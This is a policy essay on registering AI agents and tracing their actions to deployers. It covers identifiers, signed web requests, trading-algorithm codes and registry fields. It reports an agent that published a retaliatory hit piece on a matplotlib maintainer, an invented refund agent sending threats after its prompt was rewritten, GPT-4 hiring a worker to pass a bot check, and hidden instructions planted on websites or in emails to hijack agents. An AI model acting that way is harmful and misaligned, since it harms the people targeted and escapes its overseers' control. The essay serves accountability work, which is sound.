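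It would help to limit the duty to register to agents that make financial transactions or contact people, where Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most justified. The duty would then cover the refund agent, which does both, but not an agent that summarises meetings for one office. The form could also be short. The deployer would select the contractor's product from the register and add its own name, its purpose and a link to its configuration, much as public bodies will do in the EU database. If each entry took 15 minutes, all 6,000 would take 1,500 hours, or 45 minutes per company.

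"One purpose" is also vague enough to abuse, since a company could put 40 agents under a single entry called "customer service". RebelAdmin recommends separate identities for agents with distinct roles, partly because staff can then investigate or retire one without touching the others. A register could use a similar test and count two deployments if the travel company can switch off its refund agent while its booking agent keeps working. The number of users wouldn't affect the count. Microsoft's assistant Cowork has 58,000 active users inside the company, according to Redmond Channel Partner, but Microsoft counts it as one agent.

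Arbel and colleagues propose registering companies rather than products or deployments. People would own each company, called an "A-corp", and AI agents would run it. A public register would list its owners, its cryptographic keys and the limits on each agent's authority, such as a maximum of $10,000 per obligation. Argentina's Congress was considering a bill along these lines in August 2026, according to Hadfield and colleagues. Registering A-corps would give a claimant somebody to sue, but one A-corp could handle refunds, bookings and complaints, and its entry wouldn't necessarily show which configuration had produced the threats.

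It is probably better to register both products and deployments, and to link each deployment to its product. The contractor then describes the technology once, and each deployer takes responsibility for its own use of it.

### Agents that start other agents

An agent can hand parts of its task to sub-agents. Arbel and colleagues cite Kimi K2.5, a model that can direct up to 100 of them. If each of the million daily sessions started 100 sub-agents, there would be 100 million new agents a day, nearly all doing the same few jobs.

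Separate entries for sub-agents would be pointless. The parent agent's entry could list the kinds of sub-agents it may start and what they may do, while the logs record each sub-agent with a link to its parent. Chan and colleagues illustrate the value of such links with an agent that starts sub-agents at several AI companies to make scam calls. The police start from one call and follow the link to the original agent and the person behind it.

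Some child agents need their own entry. If the refund agent passes a payment to a bank's agent, the bank should register that agent because the bank deploys it. Both companies should log the handover. A permanent payment agent that serves several of the travel company's other agents should also have an entry, because the company can switch it off separately. Microsoft already recommends separate permissions for a coordinating agent and for each group of worker agents under it.

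The link between an agent and the sub-agents it creates is easy to lose. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues wrote that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. A user can also break the link deliberately by copying one agent's inputs into a new agent. The deployer should therefore be responsible for its agent's sub-agents whether or not it logged them. Otherwise, it would benefit from keeping poor logs.

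### Rewritten, moved, shared and short-lived agents

When a user rewrites an agent's instructions, where to record the change depends on how long it lasts and what it does. A customer who tells the refund agent to ignore its rules affects one session, so the log is enough. An employee who edits the saved system prompt, as somebody did on 13 March, creates a new configuration version. If the employee reassigns the agent to chase unpaid bills, its purpose has changed and the company has a new deployment. Private individuals who write instructions for their own assistants are arguably deployers too, but listing them publicly would be very intrusive, so the product's entry may have to be enough.

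When a long-lived agent moves to a new model, Chan and colleagues would change the part of its identifier that refers to the system. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and ties an agent's identity to a digital fingerprint of its model, so that a secret swap counts as tampering. This makes sense against an operator who earns a good reputation and then substitutes a malicious model. But if the travel company openly changes models, a new entry would cut the agent off from its old complaints. Chan and colleagues suggest that a saved chat should keep its identifier when a user reopens it, because earlier incidents may still be relevant. For the same reason, a deployment that changes models should keep its entry and add a dated version. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) similarly proposes a permanent identifier for each autonomous entity. The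 entry should last until the deployer or the purpose changes, even if every component is replaced before then.

Suppose the travel company and an airline jointly run an agent that rebooks passengers, and either can change its settings. This is one deployment with two deployers, and it should have one entry naming both. With separate entries, each company might leave the details to the other, as Dutch public bodies and their suppliers seem to have done. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a similar arrangement for agents that act under a contract between several parties, in which each party must sign the instruments that define the agent's authority. If the airline and the travel company run separate copies for their own customers, they have two deployments and need two entries.

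An agent that exists for ten minutes is usually an instance of something the deployer has already registered. In one of Microsoft's design patterns, software creates an identity for a worker agent from a blueprint and deletes that identity when the session ends. The log then also has to include the deployment's identifier, because otherwise an investigator may have only the name of an agent that is no longer in any directory.

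Somebody could build an agent for a single job, such as emailing 400 people, and delete it ten minutes later. This still counts as a new deployment. Software could register the agent before it starts. The entry would have to stay in the register long after the agent is deleted, because in the invented case the complaint took 45 days to reach the authority.

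## Identifiers that link an action to a register entry

Even a complete register doesn't help a customer who has only a threatening email and can't tell whether the travel company's refund, booking or complaints agent wrote it, or whether any of them did. The email has to contain an identifier that points to the right entry, and someone has to keep that identifier until the authority starts work 45 days later.

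### Identifiers, attributes and agent cards

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues divide an ID into an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a unique string, either random or encoding a fact such as when the agent started running. Attributes are any facts that might matter to someone dealing with the agent, such as its earlier incidents, test results, system prompt or the agent that created it. An ID can contain its attributes or link to them. Linking works better with a register, because an email from the agent, for example, then needs only a short string, and the deployer can correct the facts later without changing emails already sent.

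Some parties need to see less of the information in an ID than others. A hotel that deals with the agent might see only the deployer's name, while a government authority could also see who the user is. Chan and colleagues also distinguish people who receive an ID directly from the agent from those who get it later, such as auditors and regulators. The later recipients depend on the direct recipients to have kept the ID.

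The ID also has to be genuine. Someone could alter it on its way to the customer, invent one and claim that the travel company issued it, or copy the company's real ID onto messages from a different agent. Copying is the most dangerous for tracing, because it leads the investigator to a real company whose agent was not involved. Chan and colleagues suggest existing defences: encrypted connections against alteration, digital signatures against invention, and a cryptographic link between the ID and each output against copying. None of these ensures that the attributes attached to the ID are accurate. As of April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the system.

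*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al.) calls the information attached to an identifier an "agent card", which is different from the A2A Agent Cards that help agents find each other. For example, if a regulator receives reports of an agent running financial scams and the transactions carry an identifier, the regulator can match it to the agent's card and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down. The identifier could be a watermark in an image or an extra line in a request to another company's software, and a deployer might attach it only to significant actions, such as purchases.

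Their list of possible contents for the card includes the agent's goal, tools, permissions, lifetime and degree of human oversight, the components it depends on, and any red flags from earlier tests. Much of this would suit a register, but the list also includes "any humans with whom the agent has interacted", which would turn the refund agent's card into a customer list. The people and companies listed include the user, the developers and the compute provider (the company that supplies the hardware) but, oddly, not the deployer, whom the regulator in the example has to contact.

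### Signing a web request, step by step

A mechanism that could carry such an identifier is already in use on the web. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how an automated program can sign its requests to websites. Meunier, of the website security company Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, wrote the draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards.

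The method uses a pair of keys, which are long numbers. The private key creates signatures, and the public key can check them but can't create them. Suppose the refund agent has to cancel a customer's room on a hotel's website before it pays the refund:

1. The travel company creates the two keys. It keeps the private key secret, publishes the public key in a file at a web address it controls, and adds that address to the agent's register entry.
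2. The agent's software prepares the request to the hotel's website and signs it with the private key. The signature covers at least the name of the hotel's site and the address of the key file. It also includes the times at which the signature was created and expires, and a fingerprint of the key.
3. The hotel's server reads the address, fetches the key file unless it already has a recent copy, finds the key with the right fingerprint and checks the signature.
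4. If the signature is valid, the server stores the address, the fingerprint and the time with its record of the cancellation.
5. Weeks later, the hotel complains that the agent cancelled the wrong rooms. The authority searches the register for the stored address and finds the refund agent's entry.

The protocol covers the key file, the signature and the check. Meunier and Major expect websites to log the addresses, much as they log other details of visitors today, but don't require them to. Their draft doesn't involve a government register, so a law would have to require deployers to enter the address in one.

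The identifier here is the address of the key file, and the key in that file can change. A company replaces a key by publishing the new one next to the old one and later removing the old one, which is good security practice but can make an old signature impossible to check. The key in the draft's sample file is valid for 30 days, and the complaint about the refund agent took 45 days. The register should therefore keep every public key with the dates it was valid. The hotel would also have to save the signature and the signed parts of the request, because a stored address alone shows only that the hotel's server once accepted a signature.

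Companies also have to decide how many addresses to use. By default the key file sits at one fixed location on a website, so the travel company's three agents would share an identifier if they shared a site. Meunier and Major advise anyone who wants to tell two agents apart to give each its own key and key file.

The contractor has a larger version of the same problem. Meunier and Major propose that the agent's provider sign every request. If the contractor runs the agent for all 2,000 clients and signs with one key, the hotel's records will lead to the contractor's product, not the travel company. The contractor would need a separate address for each of the 6,000 deployments. The protocol allows this because an identifier can also be the address of an individual file. Software could create these files automatically.

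The protocol covers only web requests, so none of this would have marked the threatening emails. Email has its own signature system, DKIM, in which the sender's domain signs a message and selected headers (lines of technical information that most email programs hide). The travel company could put the refund agent's identifier in a signed header. Customers wouldn't notice it, but would have it for as long as they kept the email. They would have to give the authority the original message, because ordinary forwarding usually drops these headers.

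### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed parts of a request. Meunier and Major say it doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether it had permission to act. A fraudster can publish a key and sign requests as easily as an honest company can.

The protocol doesn't require the signature to cover the body of the request, where the agent would put the details of the cancellation. If the signature leaves out the body, the hotel could show that the refund agent contacted its site but not which rooms the agent asked to cancel.

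Anyone who intercepts a minimal signature can also attach it to a different request to the same hotel until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of no more than 24 hours. Cloudflare, which already checks these signatures for websites, recommends about one minute, according to Nati Elimelech's *web-bot-auth*.

Agents can choose to sign more of a request, including a digital fingerprint of its body. Meunier and Major left this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages, and computing the fingerprint would force programs to hold data they would otherwise stream. That reasoning is sensible for a search engine's crawler, but a register law should probably require the fuller signature from agents that cancel bookings or make payments.

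A signature also doesn't identify the model or its instructions, so it would stay valid after the secret model swaps that Ramil and colleagues want to prevent. They propose fingerprinting the model and comparing the agent's behaviour with the registered model's. In the invented case, the model may never have changed, but somebody rewrote the refund agent's system prompt on 13 March. The agent could have used the same key before and after the rewrite, and every signature would have been valid.

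### IP addresses, API keys, access tokens and decentralised identifiers

Investigators already use other values to find out who was behind an online action. These are the main alternatives:

| Value | What it leads to | Main weakness for tracing |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | An internet connection | It can change, and several users can share it |
| API key | A customer of one service | Other services can't recognise it |
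| Delegated access token | An account whose owner let the agent in | It can't link actions on different services |
| Decentralised identifier | A document containing a public key | Anyone can create one without proving who they are |
| Signed web request | The web address where the signer publishes its key | It covers only web requests, and most requests are unsigned |

An IP address is a number that identifies a connection to the internet. If the refund agent runs on rented computers, its address probably belongs to the cloud company, which may have rented the computers to the contractor. An investigator has to go from one company to the next, often with a legal order for each.

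An API key is a secret string that a service gives to a customer's software. A delegated access token, usually issued under a standard called OAuth, lets an agent use somebody's account without knowing the password. For an incident on a single service, a token may well be better evidence than a signature, because the service knows whose account the agent used. But Chan, Wei and colleagues point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) that a token can't link an agent's actions across services, or link sub-agents to the agent that created them.

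Decentralised identifiers are a World Wide Web Consortium standard. The owner creates one from a public key, without asking any authority. The identifier points to a document containing that key, so the owner can prove control of the identifier by signing with the private key. Ramil and colleagues argue that centrally issued identifiers suit agents badly because people copy and retire agents very quickly on platforms that have no shared registrar.

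This argument is weaker if the law creates a register, since the register would be the shared registrar. It is weaker still if the register lists deployments, which change much less often than running copies. Decentralised identifiers could still be useful alongside the register. The register could issue a "verifiable credential", a signed statement that a particular identifier belongs to a particular entry. The agent could show this credential to the hotel, which could check its signature like any other.

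In the scam-call case that Chan and colleagues describe in *IDs for AI Systems*, the telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with its record of the call. Without IDs, the police could still ask internet providers to trace the IP addresses, so Chan and colleagues conservatively conclude that IDs might only save time in such a case. The same is probably true of the refund agent, because the emails name the company. Identifiers should matter more when a message names nobody or the name is false.

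### Stolen keys, shared keys and attackers looking for targets

The protocol has no way to revoke a stolen key. The travel company can remove the key from its file, but websites that saved a copy may go on accepting it until the copy expires, which takes a day in the sample file. A thief could act in the company's name for up to a day after the company discovered the theft, and for much longer if the company didn't notice.

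Chan and colleagues warn that investigators who trust identifiers too much may accuse innocent users who lack the money or expertise to show that the system failed. They recommend that an ID should not be the only or conclusive evidence. A register could also help by recording when a deployer reported a key stolen, although a dishonest deployer might report a theft after an incident to escape blame.

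If two of the travel company's agents sign with the same private key and use the same address, the hotel can't tell which one cancelled the rooms. Meunier and Major forbid signatures based on a secret that the agent and the website both know, because either of them could have created the signature. An owner can also lend an ID to somebody else's agent. Fear of a damaged reputation may discourage this, but owners can abandon an address and start again with another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent switching addresses, since they designed the protocol for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

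Identifiers raise fewer privacy concerns for a company's refund agent than for a personal assistant. If an assistant shows the same identifier to every website, the sites can combine their records and learn where its owner shops and what the owner reads, much as they do with cookies. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to an individual.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes a system that would let websites separate wanted from unwanted automated traffic without tying a request to a particular sender. It could protect a website from overload while preserving privacy, but it would be almost useless for incident tracing.

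One compromise, suggested by Chan and colleagues in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, is for a trusted intermediary to hold the identity behind an agent and reveal it only when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. A register with a restricted section could do this, much like the licence-plate scheme that Hadfield and colleagues propose.

Identifiers may also help attackers. Chan and colleagues explain that if records of an agent's activity leak, criminals can use the identifier to pick out valuable targets and learn which services an agent often uses. They could then plant hidden instructions on a website the agent visits to make it hand over information or transfer money. A public register could make this easier if it listed each agent's tools and permissions, because anyone could search for agents that are allowed to make payments. Those fields are useful to investigators,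 but this risk is a good reason to keep them in the restricted part of the register.

### Where the standards stand

The IETF set up its working group on signed bot traffic on 23 October 2025. According to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the group planned to submit its technical specifications for approval in April 2026 and its operational advice in August. Meunier and Major's protocol was still a draft in September, so the group missed its April date. An earlier version with a slightly different format is in use, so websites may have to support both for some time.

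The group's scope includes AI agents that visit websites for a user, such as the refund agent at the hotel. It excludes connections between agents, software interfaces that people don't use directly, and the identity of the user. The standard would therefore not apply if the travel company's agent negotiated with the hotel's agent.

A related IETF draft describes a "Signature Agent Card", in which the operator of a signing agent publishes the agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. This is closer to a register entry than a file containing only keys. But the operator writes and hosts the card, so an investigator who needs the version from the date of an incident would have to rely on somebody having saved a copy.

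Official work in the United States is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, NIST asks companies and government bodies how organisations should identify agents and control their access to internal systems, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* explains that NIST proposes to build a demonstration with commercially available technology and publish a practical guide.

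The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a talk on NIST's next steps in November. The project concerns agents inside businesses, and a guide for companies wouldn't by itself give a customer anything to look up.

### Identifiers for trading algorithms

The EU and India already require firms to identify trading algorithms, though in different ways. These algorithms buy and sell on financial markets by following rules, often much faster than a person could, and one that is faulty or built to deceive can disrupt the market.

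The detailed rules that accompany MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, require investment firms to identify the person or algorithm within the firm that decided to buy or sell. Firms do this in field 57 of the trade reports they must send to regulators, according to Better Regulation's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*. The firm chooses the algorithm's designation itself, but the copy of the rule held by the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, requires a unique designation for each set of code or trading strategy. A regulator can therefore ask the firm about one particular algorithm.

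Firms must also identify the person or algorithm that chose where and how to carry out the order. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) explains that this person or algorithm may be responsible for market abuse. Similar identifiers would be useful for AI agents. One agent might decide that a customer deserves a refund while another makes the payment, and an investigator would want to know which of them made the mistake.

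The reports cover only completed trades, so an algorithm that flooded an exchange with orders and cancelled them all would not appear in them. A companion regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), partly fills this gap by requiring high-frequency trading firms to keep records of their orders. Field 57 covers only decisions that the firm makes for itself or for a client who has left the decision to the firm, so it would not identify an algorithm that a private investor runs at home.

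India's rules cover retail investors. SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from the country's market regulator, requires a unique identifier on every algorithmic order that reaches a broker through its software interface. The stock exchange issues the identifier, and its stated purpose is to establish an audit trail. A broker needs the exchange's permission before offering each algorithm, and approval for any later change. If users can't see how an algorithm works, its provider must register it again whenever the logic changes.

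The National Stock Exchange of India also requires a 13-digit code that shows how an order arrived, set out in its *Corrigendum to "Safer participation of Retail investors in Algorithmic trading"* (2025). For orders from a dealer's terminal, the first 12 digits give the postcode, branch and terminal. For orders from an investor's own software, the first 12 digits are all 4s. The last digit shows whether an algorithm placed the order, and for investors' software it must be one of the values that mean "algorithmic". The code doesn't name the algorithm; the exchange uses a separate identifier for that.

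The broker must be able to trace each order to the people behind it. SEBI requires a separate API key for each combination of software vendor and client, and a fixed IP address that the broker has approved. These tools work poorly across the open internet, but they work here because one broker issues the key, knows the client and sees every order. The broker is also solely responsible for handling investors' complaints, so an investor doesn't have to find out who wrote the software.

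Small investors who write their own algorithms have to register them only above a certain speed, initially ten orders a second, according to the broker Angel One. Slower algorithms carry a generic identifier, which shows only that an algorithm placed the order, so an investigator has to rely on the client's account to find out whose it was. A register of AI agents could treat low-risk personal assistants the same way.

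The change was slow even in this tightly controlled market. SEBI planned to apply the rules from 1 August 2025 but postponed them twice, the second time because most brokers needed longer to adapt their systems. Under its later circular, SEBI (2025), brokers who missed interim deadlines could not take on new clients for this kind of trading from 5 January 2026. The rules have applied to all brokers since 1 April 2026, almost 14 months after SEBI issued them.

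Exchanges can enforce identifiers because every order must go through an exchange to reach the market. Every order has the same fields, so software can check for a missing or impossible code before the order does any harm. India's exchanges can also use a "kill switch" to stop all orders from one algorithm. Brokers have a strong reason to cooperate because they would lose business if the regulator restricted them.

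On the open internet, anyone can send a request to a hotel's website, and most requests carry no signature. If the hotel refused all unsigned requests, it would lose nearly all its human visitors. An unsigned request isn't evidence of bad intent either, because the sender may be a person or an ordinary program that doesn't implement the standard.

Some companies, however, can withhold a service an agent needs until it has an identifier. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al.) suggests that governments could make banks ask for an ID when an agent makes a large transaction, and that telephone companies could require one before letting an agent make calls. Some Chinese app stores already ask for a filing number before they list an app. A payment company could similarly refuse to pay out the refund agent's refunds until the travel company had registered the agent. Sending the threats, though, required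 only an email account. An email provider could also demand an identifier, but it would first have to work out which of the travel company's emails came from an agent rather than an employee.

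## Recording the deployer and the other responsible parties

Once the authority has used an identifier to find the refund agent's entry, the entry has to show who is involved with the agent. The travel company is the deployer, and the head of its customer service department looks after the agent. The contractor built it, rents the computers it runs on and pays for the model through its own account. A customer starts each session by asking for a refund.

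Kolt (2026), writing in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, calls this the "many hands problem", in which those who design, deploy and use an agent may each bear some responsibility for the harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) assumes a simpler arrangement, in which a single operator builds the agent, controls its system prompt and tools, and holds the account with the model provider. This fits a hobbyist well, but in the refund case the account leads to the contractor and not to the company whose customers received the threats.

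### What each party knows and can stop

| Party | What it knows | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Travel company (deployer) | Its customers, the agent's purpose and any complaints | The agent's access to email and refunds |
| Head of customer service | Why the company changed the agent, if staff report changes | The agent, but only with the right permissions |
| Contractor (builder and account holder) | The code, the tools and its other clients | The software, for one client or for all |
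| Cloud company (host) | Who rents the computers | The computers |
| Model provider | The text going into and out of the model, the time and the account | The account's access to the model |
| Customer (user) | One request and its reply | That session |

Chocron and colleagues explain why no party can solve the case alone. The victim sees the harmful action, but not which company's model or whose account was behind it. The model provider has the account and the text, but can't see what the agent did with it. In the refund case, the provider might find 400 threats in its records without knowing that anyone had received them.

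If the contractor uses one model account for all its clients, the provider can't tell from the account which client's agent wrote the threats. Blocking the account would also shut down the agents of companies that had done nothing wrong. The contractor should therefore have a separate account or key for each deployment.

The authority could still follow this chain by asking one company after another. Chocron and colleagues accept that this works for individual incidents, but they worry about the number of incidents, because each one requires several organisations to search their records and give permission.

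Stopping the agent is more urgent. Suppose it sent eight messages a minute, so all 400 took 50 minutes. If the email provider had noticed the burst and reached somebody who stopped the agent at 02:30, 240 customers would not have received a threat. The head of customer service was probably asleep and may not have known how to switch the agent off. An engineer on night duty at the contractor would have been a better contact.

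### Six fields

This division of knowledge and control suggests six fields:

| Field | The refund agent's entry | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer's legal identity | The travel company's registered name, country and company number | Everything |
| Accountable person | The head of customer service and a deputy | Job titles |
| Halt contact | The contractor's night engineer | A form that forwards urgent messages |
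| Suppliers, with start and end dates | The contractor and the model provider | Names and dates |
| Hosting and model accounts | Two account numbers, both in the contractor's name | Nothing |
| Authority | Acts for the travel company, may refund up to €500 per booking and may start payment sub-agents | A short summary |

The company number matters because a travel brand may belong to a group of companies with similar names, only one of which runs the agent. An international group could use a legal entity identifier, a 20-character code common in finance. Either identifier lets the authority look up the current address and directors in an existing register, so the travel company doesn't have to keep a second copy up to date.

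Banks already use company registers in this way. Arbel and colleagues describe how a bank, before lending to a company, checks that the company exists and is in good standing, finds out who manages it, and asks those managers to confirm that whoever requested the loan had authority to do so. An agent register could also check with a company's managers, since otherwise anyone could enter the travel company's number and make it look responsible for a stranger's agent.

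The supplier field needs dates because contracts end. If the travel company had replaced the contractor on 1 April, an authority relying on an undated entry would have contacted the new supplier on 28 April. That supplier could truthfully have said it knew nothing about the night of 14 March.

The account fields should contain account numbers, never passwords or API keys. With the right number, the cloud company and the model provider can preserve the relevant records before they are automatically deleted. The accounts also show who pays, which can help if the registered deployer turns out to be a company with no staff.

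*Law at the Speed of AI* recommends registering an agent at its creation, together with the person who created it and the authority that person gave it. If the travel company registered its agent only after an incident, the register would contain no independent evidence of who had authorised the agent at the time.

The authority field states who the agent acts for and within what limits. According to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), the planned codes should make it possible to specify whether an agent may only view data, prepare a document, draw up a payment, or act up to a financial limit. *Law at the Speed of AI* summarises a proposal by Wickramaratna that adds borrowing restrictions, an expiry date and whether the agent may delegate.

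An agent can also act for two parties at once, known in law as coprincipals. Kolt notes that the same actor may change roles during a single transaction. For example, the agent shared by the travel company and the airline might act for the airline when it changes a flight and for the travel company when it refunds a hotel. The entry should state which company the agent acts for in each kind of task.

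### From user to agent to sub-agent

Under American common law, Kolt explains, a human agent can normally appoint a subagent in only two situations. The first is when the agent reasonably believes, from something the principal has said or done, that the principal consents. The second is an emergency in which the agent can't reach the principal and has to protect the principal's interests. The agent is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

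These rules fit AI agents poorly. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, most laws on delegation presume that the actors have legal recognition, which an AI agent lacks. Kolt adds that establishing what an AI agent "believes" is hard and controversial. A register can avoid the need to establish an agent's beliefs by having the deployer state in advance whether the agent may delegate, for which tasks and up to what limit.

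With this permission in the register and each use of it in the logs, a refund might go like this:

1. The register entry allows the refund agent to refund up to €500 per booking and to start payment sub-agents.
2. A customer asks for €180. The log records the request and the session it came from.
3. The refund agent starts a sub-agent. A delegation record identifies both of them, describes the task, and allows one payment of up to €180 within ten minutes.
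4. The sub-agent asks the bank to pay and includes the number of the delegation record.

Suppose €1,800 leaves the account. If the delegation record allowed €180, the sub-agent exceeded its limit. If it allowed €1,800, the refund agent passed on permission it didn't have. If the register entry allowed refunds of €5,000, the fault probably lies with whoever at the travel company set that limit. Without the delegation record, the authority could not tell whether the sub-agent exceeded its limit or the refund agent set that limit too high.

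Software can enforce these limits as well as record them. In Arbel and colleagues' design, an agent that holds a company's digital key gives its sub-agent a token valid only for a limited purpose. A bank could then refuse the €1,800 payment.

*Who Governs the Machine?* warns that agents often pass instructions and credentials along chains in which nobody has verified the links or assigned responsibility. It describes a model called ARIA that records every delegation between agents as a separate, cryptographically verifiable relationship. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend tracking delegation to find where a security breach began, but point out that the logging duties in the EU's AI Act don't prescribe a field for it.

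Kolt asks whether a subagent should report only to the agent that appointed it or also to the human principal. For tracing, it should report to both, because the appointing agent may be the one that failed. The records should also cover people whom agents hire. Kolt cites an OpenAI report in which researchers used GPT-4 to recruit an online worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. If the refund agent hired a freelancer to call customers, the authority would want that step recorded too.

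A complete delegation chain can still name the wrong person as its origin. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law lacks adequate tools to deal with shadow principals, parties who steer an agent but are not its user. For example, a stranger could hide an instruction in an email that the refund agent reads. The delegation record should therefore identify the message or document that prompted the delegation, so that an investigator doesn't automatically blame the customer who was using the agent.

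### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a free charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it under a policy that every contribution must involve a human who understands the code. The agent then searched the internet for information about him and published a 1,100-word article accusing him of prejudice and insecurity.

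Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes an agent that no company could shut down, because it ran on OpenClaw, free software that people can install on their own computers without identifying themselves. Shambaugh thought it was impossible to find out whose computer the agent was on. He publicly asked the operator to contact him, anonymously if they preferred, and to disclose the model and the contents of SOUL.md, the file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality.

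With help from a reader, Shambaugh then reconstructed the agent's activity on GitHub, the platform where it had submitted its code. It had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the article eight hours in. The nonstop activity was good evidence that software was doing the work, but it didn't show who owned the agent. The agent's comments didn't either, and in one it claimed to have deployed itself. Shambaugh asked anyone who came forward to prove ownership by posting a unique key from one of the agent's accounts.

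About six days after the article appeared, the operator came forward anonymously. Shambaugh reports that the operator had set up the agent as a "social experiment" on a virtual machine with its own accounts, and had switched between models from several providers so that no single provider saw everything the agent did. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before publication, and said they had supervised the agent mostly through replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me".

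SOUL.md, which the agent could edit, contained lines such as "Don't stand down", and the operator didn't know when some of them were added. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the article without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person pretended to be an agent. He couldn't verify the operator's story, and the logs that might have shown what happened weren't public.

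The case shows why legal identity needs to be checked separately from control of an account. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al.) defines identity binding as confirming who somebody is and linking that identity to an agent or its actions. The operator's post on the agent's blog was fairly good evidence of a link to the agent, but nobody confirmed who the operator was.

Recording the deployer's verified legal identity and linking it to the agent's GitHub account would have shortened the search. Recording the model account would have been less useful, because Shambaugh didn't know which providers to ask. A halt contact could have helped even sooner, because Shambaugh was willing to deal with an anonymous operator, and a forwarded message could have reached that person on the first day, while the agent was still submitting code to other projects.

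All of this assumes the operator would have registered, which is doubtful given how carefully they separated the agent from their own data. GitHub could have required registration for accounts that agents run. Shambaugh calls for rules of this kind, which would make operators liable, make ownership traceable, and require platforms to enforce both.

### What company law could offer deployers

Deployers have little reason to volunteer for a register if its main effect is to make them easier to sue. Werbach borrows an incentive from company law. In his tiered scheme, standard registration brings legal protections, including limited liability. If a deployer abused the protection, a court could set it aside and hold the people behind the agent liable, as courts sometimes do with companies.

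Besides the surety bond, the top tier requires a Ricardian contract for settling disputes, written so that both people and software can read it. Werbach also expects the register to give insurers the information they need to offer cover. Insurance would then attract more deployers, and the scheme could grow without a government mandate.

This seems a good deal for an honest business with assets to protect, but the people it harms may recover less money. Suppose a court awards each of the 400 customers €500, or €200,000 in total. If the protection capped the travel company's liability at a bond of €50,000, each customer would get €125, a quarter of the award, though they would find the defendant faster. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring larger bonds for agents with more permissions, or by offering cheaper insurance as the incentive and leaving liability unchanged.

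Kolt surveys proposals that involve less legal change, including identifiers that show an agent took part in an activity and identifiers comparable to business registrations. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that such an identifier establishes only that an agent was involved, and that the record should name the legal person responsible for the agent. This objection is sound for a bare serial number but weaker for an identifier that works like a company number, because a company number already identifies a legal person.

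A more radical idea is to give the agent its own company. An op-ed in Fortune (2026) proposes that Delaware create the "artificial intelligence company", so that there is a defined party to hold responsible and seek damages from. According to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*, an AI agent would direct the company, which could own property and be a party to lawsuits. The company's single member, a person or an organisation, would have a duty to keep it adequately funded. These companies could operate only within a supervised trial scheme.

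The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the op-ed was written by the official who would run the scheme and the founder of Norm Ai, the start-up building it. Neither is a neutral judge of whether the scheme would work.

The A-corps that Arbel and colleagues propose have a similar purpose. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) explains that they would help enforcement because the law can confiscate an agent's money and computing power if a registered company owns them. Confiscation would be a strong threat against an agent that earns its own income, but the refund agent owns nothing, and the authority can already fine the travel company.

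Both kinds of company would give the authority a name to trace, but the register would also need the supplier and account fields. If the travel company set up an "artificial intelligence company" for refunds, the authority would still have to find the contractor, the host and the model provider.

### Shell companies, privacy and scapegoats

A travel company that expected trouble could create a subsidiary with €1 in the bank and register that as the deployer. The entry would be complete and accurate but almost useless to anyone seeking compensation. PYMNTS reports that under the Delaware proposal, the member would lose limited liability for underfunding the company or using it for fraud. But a claimant would normally have to prove the underfunding or fraud in court, and the member might have no money either. A bond is more reliable because the money is set aside before any harm occurs.

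A shell company hinders compensation more than tracing, because the register can require the deployer to name whoever ultimately owns or controls it, with dates. The account fields provide a check on this, since a company with only €1 can't pay for a model and the bill will show the name of whoever does.

Private individuals have more to lose from a register than companies do. Chan and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity can threaten people's safety and discourage whistleblowers. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and demographic but withheld them because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. If a public register had listed the operator's name and address while thousands of people were reading about the case, the result could have been worse than the original article.

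Hadfield and colleagues propose a licence-plate scheme in which the third party holding such data would disclose it only through due process of law after an agent had caused harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* similarly proposes a register whose records don't show names. Either arrangement would work with the forwarding form for halt requests, so a victim could reach an operator without learning who it was. But the third party would hold a list of everyone who runs an agent, which hackers and governments would want to get. That is another reason to require registration only for agents that contact people or make payments.

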